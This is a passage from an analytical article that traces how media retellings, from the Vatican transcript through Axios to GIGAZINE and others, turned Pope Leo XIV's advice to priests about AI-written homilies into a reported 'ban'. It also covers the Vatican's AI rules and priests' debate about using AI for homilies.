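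Japanese headlines are also hard to translate because they often end in a noun, with no verb and sometimes no subject. 呼びかけ (*yobikake*, "appeal") still implies that someone is appealing to someone else. But a headline ending in 禁止 (*kinshi*, "prohibition") may not show who prohibited the act or whether the prohibition is already in force, so a translator who wants a complete English sentence has to supply both.

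## How later coverage joined the remark to Vatican rules on AI

On 24 April 2026, nine weeks after the meeting, the American news site Axios published *The pope moves to police AI*, which used the remark as evidence that the Vatican was "quietly positioning itself as a global referee of what's real". Earlier coverage had mostly treated the remark as news about priests and homilies. Axios presented it alongside Vatican rules on AI that do contain prohibitions, and within three days at least two sites were describing a ban.

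### What Axios reported

Axios based its argument on the Vatican's cybersecurity partnerships, the AI guidelines and monitoring inside Vatican City, and Church leaders' warnings of a "crisis of truth" caused by AI-generated content. It reported that the Holy See was moving faster than "most other legacy institutions" to shape rules, but named no other institution for comparison.

Axios quoted two American professors. Thomas Ryan, a theologian at Loyola University New Orleans, called AI good insofar as it "promotes and uplifts humans" but added that it could degrade human dignity. He also mentioned the divide between the haves and the have-nots. Andrew Chesnut, who chairs Catholic studies at Virginia Commonwealth University, thought Vatican officials were "very worried about fake news" because faked voices and videos had become so much more common. He described their approach as cautious and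 a deliberate effort to set limits. Axios quoted neither man on homilies, so their comments don't help show whether priests were under a rule.

The article also covered speculation, mostly online, that the Vatican might build a "truth engine" to authenticate information or decide what is real. Axios found "no public evidence that such a tool exists". This was a useful check on its own thesis, since a truth engine would have been the most literal way for the Vatican to judge what is real.

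Midway through its article, Axios wrote that Leo "told priests not to use AI to write homilies or to seek 'likes'", crediting the National Catholic Reporter, and quoted his argument that AI cannot share faith. The next point began "The Vatican last year also issued" and introduced the city-state's AI framework, though the decree dates from December 2024. Each statement is nearly accurate on its own, but "also" makes the advice and the framework sound like parts of one programme. A few lines later, Axios used the verb "prohibit" for the framework, and a hurried reader could easily think it applied to the homilies too.

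### Whether "police" fits

Policing something means making people follow rules about it, which requires rules and a way to check compliance. The items in the article fit that description to very different degrees.

| Item | What it involves | Does "police" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity partnerships | Defending computer systems | Barely |
| Vatican City guidelines | Prohibitions, with a commission to monitor AI use | Yes, inside the city state |
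| Warnings of a "crisis of truth" | Public argument | No |
| Remark to Rome's priests | Advice, with no monitoring | No |
| "Truth engine" | Online speculation | It would, if one existed |

Only the guidelines fit the headline well, and they took effect under Francis, four months before Leo's election. Because the headline's subject is "The pope", it attributes Francis's rules to Leo. Only the advice about homilies and TikTok was certainly Leo's own.

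The headline can reasonably be defended, because Leo now governs Vatican City and has left the guidelines in place. He is responsible for them, as any new head of government is responsible for existing law. "Moves to" also suggests an attempt still under way. But Axios itself concluded that the Vatican "can't control AI" and was betting on moral authority, which is different from police power.

Even the Vatican's formal teaching on AI may not bind Catholics in the way the headline suggests. *AI Jesus*, published in 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, reported the views of the ethicists Alexander Filipović and Anna Puzio on *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on AI. They thought nobody should understand it as a binding regulation. If they are right about a considered document, there is even less reason to treat an aside in a question-and-answer session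 as binding.

### Six stages from "invite" to "banned"

The remark reached Axios through a short series of reports, most of which cite the one before. GIGAZINE, a Japanese technology site with an English edition, published its version on 27 April. The table shows the wording at each stage and where it falls on the five-step scale. A dash marks wording that contains no request about homilies.

| Stage | Date (2026) | Headline | Step | Text | Step |
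|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official transcript | 20 Feb | None | – | "I invite you to resist" | 1 |
| Vatican News | 20 Feb | "Be friends, beware of envy and the internet" | – | "warned against" | 2 |
| OSV News | 21 Feb | "tells priests not to" | 3 | "urged" | 2 |
| National Catholic Reporter | Undated | "tells" | 3 | "urged" | 2 |
| Axios | 24 April | "moves to police AI" | – | "told priests not to" | 3 |
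| GIGAZINE, English edition | 27 April | "has banned the use of AI to create sermons" | 5 | "instructed" | 4 |

Cernuzio had reported Leo XIV's invitation as a warning, and Mares used both "tells" and the milder "urged". The National Catholic Reporter kept both of her verbs and the statement that priests "should resist" the temptation, so its readers could still see that the headline was worded more strongly than the rest of the story.

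Axios kept the headline's verb and left out the others. It also dropped the comparison with unused muscles and kept only the argument about faith. The comparison sounds like advice because people can exercise their minds more or less, whereas "will never be able to share faith" doesn't allow for degrees. Dropping the comparison made the passage sound more absolute, although every quoted word came from the National Catholic Reporter.

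In nine weeks, the wording had become two steps stronger, going from "invite" to "told". GIGAZINE's text went one step further and its headline two. The headline also described a different kind of act, since only an authority can ban something. A smaller error is the present perfect "has banned", which makes a remark from February sound like a new decision in April.

The word "instructed" in the text already made the remark an order, so the headline writer was only partly responsible. But a reader of "has banned the use of AI to create sermons" would probably imagine a rule for the whole Church, whereas an instruction goes to particular people.

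It is unclear whether the claim of a ban first appeared in Japanese or in English, because searches did not find GIGAZINE's Japanese headline. If that headline ended in 禁止 ("prohibition"), the English edition translated it faithfully and the exaggeration was already in the Japanese. If it used a milder word, someone preparing the English edition added the claim of a ban. The word "instructed" doesn't show which happened, since a translator could have used it for a Japanese word meaning either direction or guidance.

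Japanese editors have compact alternatives to 禁止. In October, AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reported Leo's view that nobody should give AI legal personhood or rights. The noun 主張 (*shuchō*, "assertion") shows that he was stating an opinion. The opening sentence uses the verbs "sounded the alarm" and "appealed", which are both on the second step of the scale. A headline about homilies could have used similar words without being longer.

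### Other retellings of Axios

GIGAZINE wasn't the first to read a ban into the Axios article. By 26 April, the AI news site Ben's Bites had linked to Contreras's piece under the title *How the Vatican is moving faster than most legacy institutions*. The rest of the title lists "an AI framework, banning use of AI to write homilies, more". This could mean that the ban is a separate measure or that it is part of the framework, and both are wrong. There is no evidence that anyone at GIGAZINE saw this title, and the two sites could have made the same mistake independently.

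The summary posted by giuliomagnifico in *Vatican positions itself as global moral referee on AI* resolves the ambiguity incorrectly. It states that the Vatican has "issued guidelines prohibiting priests" from writing homilies with AI or seeking an audience on social media. This gives Leo's advice to priests the legal force of Vatican City's guidelines, which do not cover homilies. A few lines below, the same page correctly quotes the Axios sentence that was the source of the error, with the wording "told priests not to".

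The supposed ban on social media is even less plausible than the one on homilies. The week after the meeting, National Catholic Register published *Pope Leo Encourages a Digital Examination of Conscience for Priests*, by someone who manages social media for some of the most widely followed priests in the United States. A rule against seeking engagement would have threatened that person's job, but the headline presents the pope's words as encouraging priests to examine their motives. The photograph shows a priest, Leo Patalinghug, filming for his own channels.

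Other writers repeated Axios's account without reporting a ban. eWeek's *Vatican Moves to Police AI as Deepfakes Fuel ‘Crisis of Truth’* (2026), also from 27 April, used "banning" only for the Vatican's guidelines and wrote that Leo told priests "not to rely on" AI tools for sermons. It credited the quotation to the "National Catholic Reporter via Axios", so readers could see that it was at least third-hand. But eWeek also called the Church a "quiet regulator" and introduced the remark by saying that the Vatican's guidance "extends into daily practice". Despite the mild wording, this makes the advice to Rome's priests sound as if it applied the city state's rules.

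More surprisingly, The Trumpet's *Vatican moves to police AI* wrote that Leo "told priests not to", even though a papal ban would have suited its argument well. The magazine is openly hostile to the Catholic Church and warned that the Vatican wanted to increase Catholicism's power over "peoples, governments and nations". It described Leo as taking "strong action to control artificial intelligence", and changed Axios's "most other legacy institutions" to "most governments". The article also misquoted him as saying that AI cannot share "real faith". He had spoken of a "true homily" and of "the faith", so the magazine may have accidentally moved the adjective from one noun to the other.

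Three of these five retellings of the Axios article, counting GIGAZINE's, turned the remark into a ban or prohibition. Such words were rare in headlines and standfirsts in the first two waves of coverage. The comparison is only suggestive, because five is a small number and a search for claims about a ban will tend to find pages that contain them. But unlike the February stories, the three drew on an article that put the remark next to real prohibitions, which is a likely cause. It may also have mattered that the Ben's Bites title and The Next Web's standfirst attribute the ban to the Vatican, since readers expect institutions to make rules, whereas a man talking to a room of priests may be giving advice.

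### A commission and an encyclical

Leo soon took more formal steps on AI. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he approved a commission on AI, drawn from several Vatican departments, in a rescript dated 12 May and published on 16 May. A rescript of this type is an official written record of a decision the pope made in an audience, so what Leo decides in conversation can become a formal act if an official records it as one. The Vatican instead published his words to the priests as part of a transcript. The commission makes "moves to police AI" a little more apt in hindsight, though setting up a commission does not forbid anything.

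Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), followed on 25 May. An encyclical is a major teaching letter from a pope. The Associated Press's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reported that he wanted AI developers to work for the common good rather than profit. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) led with his comparison of the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and weakens truth. Axios now described the Vatican as seeking to become "a central moral authority", which suits a teaching letter better than "police". The pope cannot regulate AI outside Vatican City, so his call for regulation asks governments to act.

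Neither report opened with preaching or mentioned a ban on AI homilies. The page with giuliomagnifico's summary links to four more stories about the encyclical, whose headlines all contain "calls for" and don't mention homilies. These are only a few stories, and a longer report could have mentioned the February remark further down, but the supposed ban was evidently not standard background by then.

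It is less clear whether the encyclical itself discusses preaching. The best indirect evidence is *Priests* (Cameli, 2026), an article that the Jesuit magazine America published on 10 June, sixteen days after the encyclical. Louis Cameli, a priest of the Archdiocese of Chicago, asked whether an AI homily could be as good as a priest's and answered that Leo did not think so, "and not just in his new encyclical". He therefore saw the encyclical as relevant, but he went back to the meeting with Rome's priests for Leo's view on homilies specifically. If the encyclical had contained a new rule on homilies, or even a strong passage about them, he would probably have quoted it. The encyclical runs to about 50,000 words, so it could still mention preaching in passing.

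### The argument among priests

The full headline of Cameli's article is worded as a request to priests, "Please, don't let A.I. write your homilies for you", which would be unnecessary if the pope had forbidden the practice. Cameli wrote that Leo "told them to resist the temptation", which is slightly firmer than "invited" but otherwise keeps the phrase, and he mentioned no rule or penalty. He agreed with Leo but thought the pope's assessment "needs more development".

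Cameli began with a friend who had heard a well-organised, apparently accurate homily and felt that AI had generated it. Cameli, who was almost 82, then asked ChatGPT what he himself had said about synodality, the Church's term for making decisions by listening and consulting widely. In about a minute it produced a three-page report that summarised his work better than he could have. If software can explain a priest's own writing better than he can, the case against AI homilies cannot depend on inaccuracy or poor organisation.

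Cameli argued that preaching shares a person, Jesus Christ, between one believer and another, and that information plays a supporting role. He cited the motto of the Dominican order, *contemplata aliis tradere*, "to hand on to others what we ourselves have contemplated". Preaching is also both intimate and public, in his view, because the preacher discloses something of his inner life to anyone who will listen. Cameli concluded that AI cannot sustain this combination.

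The motto strengthens Leo's argument against the objection that a priest who reads out a chatbot's text is still a believer. On Cameli's account, the priest must also have contemplated what he hands on, and a priest who gets his text from a chatbot on Saturday night has not done so. The argument is weaker against a priest who has thought and prayed about the readings all week and then wants help with the wording.

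Cameli also claimed that parishioners know, "at least intuitively", whether a priest believes what he is preaching. That intuition is a doubtful way to detect AI. His friend had only an unconfirmed feeling about a homily, and a nervous priest reading his own carefully written text might give the same impression. Cameli's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a priest who deceives everyone has still not passed on anything he contemplated.

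He also applied the argument beyond clergy, to parents, teachers, catechists and lay evangelizers, whom a ban on AI homilies would not affect. He advised people to keep assessing whether each means of communication can convey the personal, intimate and public sides of proclamation, which leaves them to judge particular tools for themselves.

Five weeks later, America Magazine's *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026), a 17 July episode of its preaching podcast, treated the matter as a practical question. It featured Brendan McGuire, a pastor in Silicon Valley, on "how and how not to" use the technology. McGuire told priests who don't spend time on their homilies that ChatGPT or Claude would "do a better job than you". His comparison is about what the congregation hears and Leo's comparison with muscles was about the effect on the priest, but they are compatible, since both men were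 criticising priests who skip the work. The magazine's editors probably did not believe the pope had forbidden using AI for homilies, since they published advice on how to do it and mentioned no ban in the headline or summary.

The matter was still open in December, when Hunter (2026), in *AI homilies highlight the need to expand preaching roles*, asked in the magazine U.S. Catholic, "How are we OK with turning to AI for homilies", but not to the women who make up half the Church. The question assumes that at least some Catholics accept AI homilies. It also draws attention to an oddity in Church law, which bars women, like all lay people, from giving the homily at Mass (Canon 767) but has no comparable canon to stop a priest from getting his text from a chatbot. Someone who believed the pope had banned AI homilies would miss this contrast, which gives Hunter's question its force.

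### An "anti-AI stance"

By October, some technology writers were presenting Leo's statements as part of a general campaign against AI. On 2 October, Tom's Guide's *'Algorithms lack the spark of humanity'* reported that he "continues his anti-AI stance" by denouncing AI-generated art. The writer, Scott Younker, opened by crediting Leo with "strong, welcome choices regarding artificial intelligence".

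"Anti-AI" is too broad a label for Leo. He had asked technologists in November 2025 to put AI at the service of evangelization, and his January message accepted it as a help with some tasks. He objects to particular uses, usually where a machine stands in for a person, as in art and homilies. The label does reflect that his objections have something in common, but readers who already think of him as anti-AI are more likely to believe that he banned it somewhere.

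Axios used two headlines for the same statement about art. The one on the page read that Leo "calls on church to ally with artists against AI". The one for search engines and social media, which *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"* (Scribner, 2026) also carried, ended with Leo wanting artists and the Church "to fight back". "Calls on" is an ordinary way to describe an appeal, while "fight back" suggests that AI attacked first. As with the homilies, people who saw only the link got the more combative version.

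### Corrections and clarifications

Searches for later coverage turned up no published correction of the claim that Leo banned AI homilies, and no Vatican clarification of what he meant. Neither was searched for specifically, so one may exist. Editors can also change a headline without leaving a note, and the Press Office can answer a reporter privately.

The Axios article carries no correction note, but it needed little correction, because "told priests not to" is a defensible paraphrase. The clearer errors were on pages that summarised or translated the article, whose wording Axios did not control. The Vatican had published the full dialogue the day after the meeting, so any reporter could check which verb the pope used. A formal denial might also have caused a new misunderstanding, since many readers would have taken "Vatican says pope did not ban AI homilies" as permission to use them.
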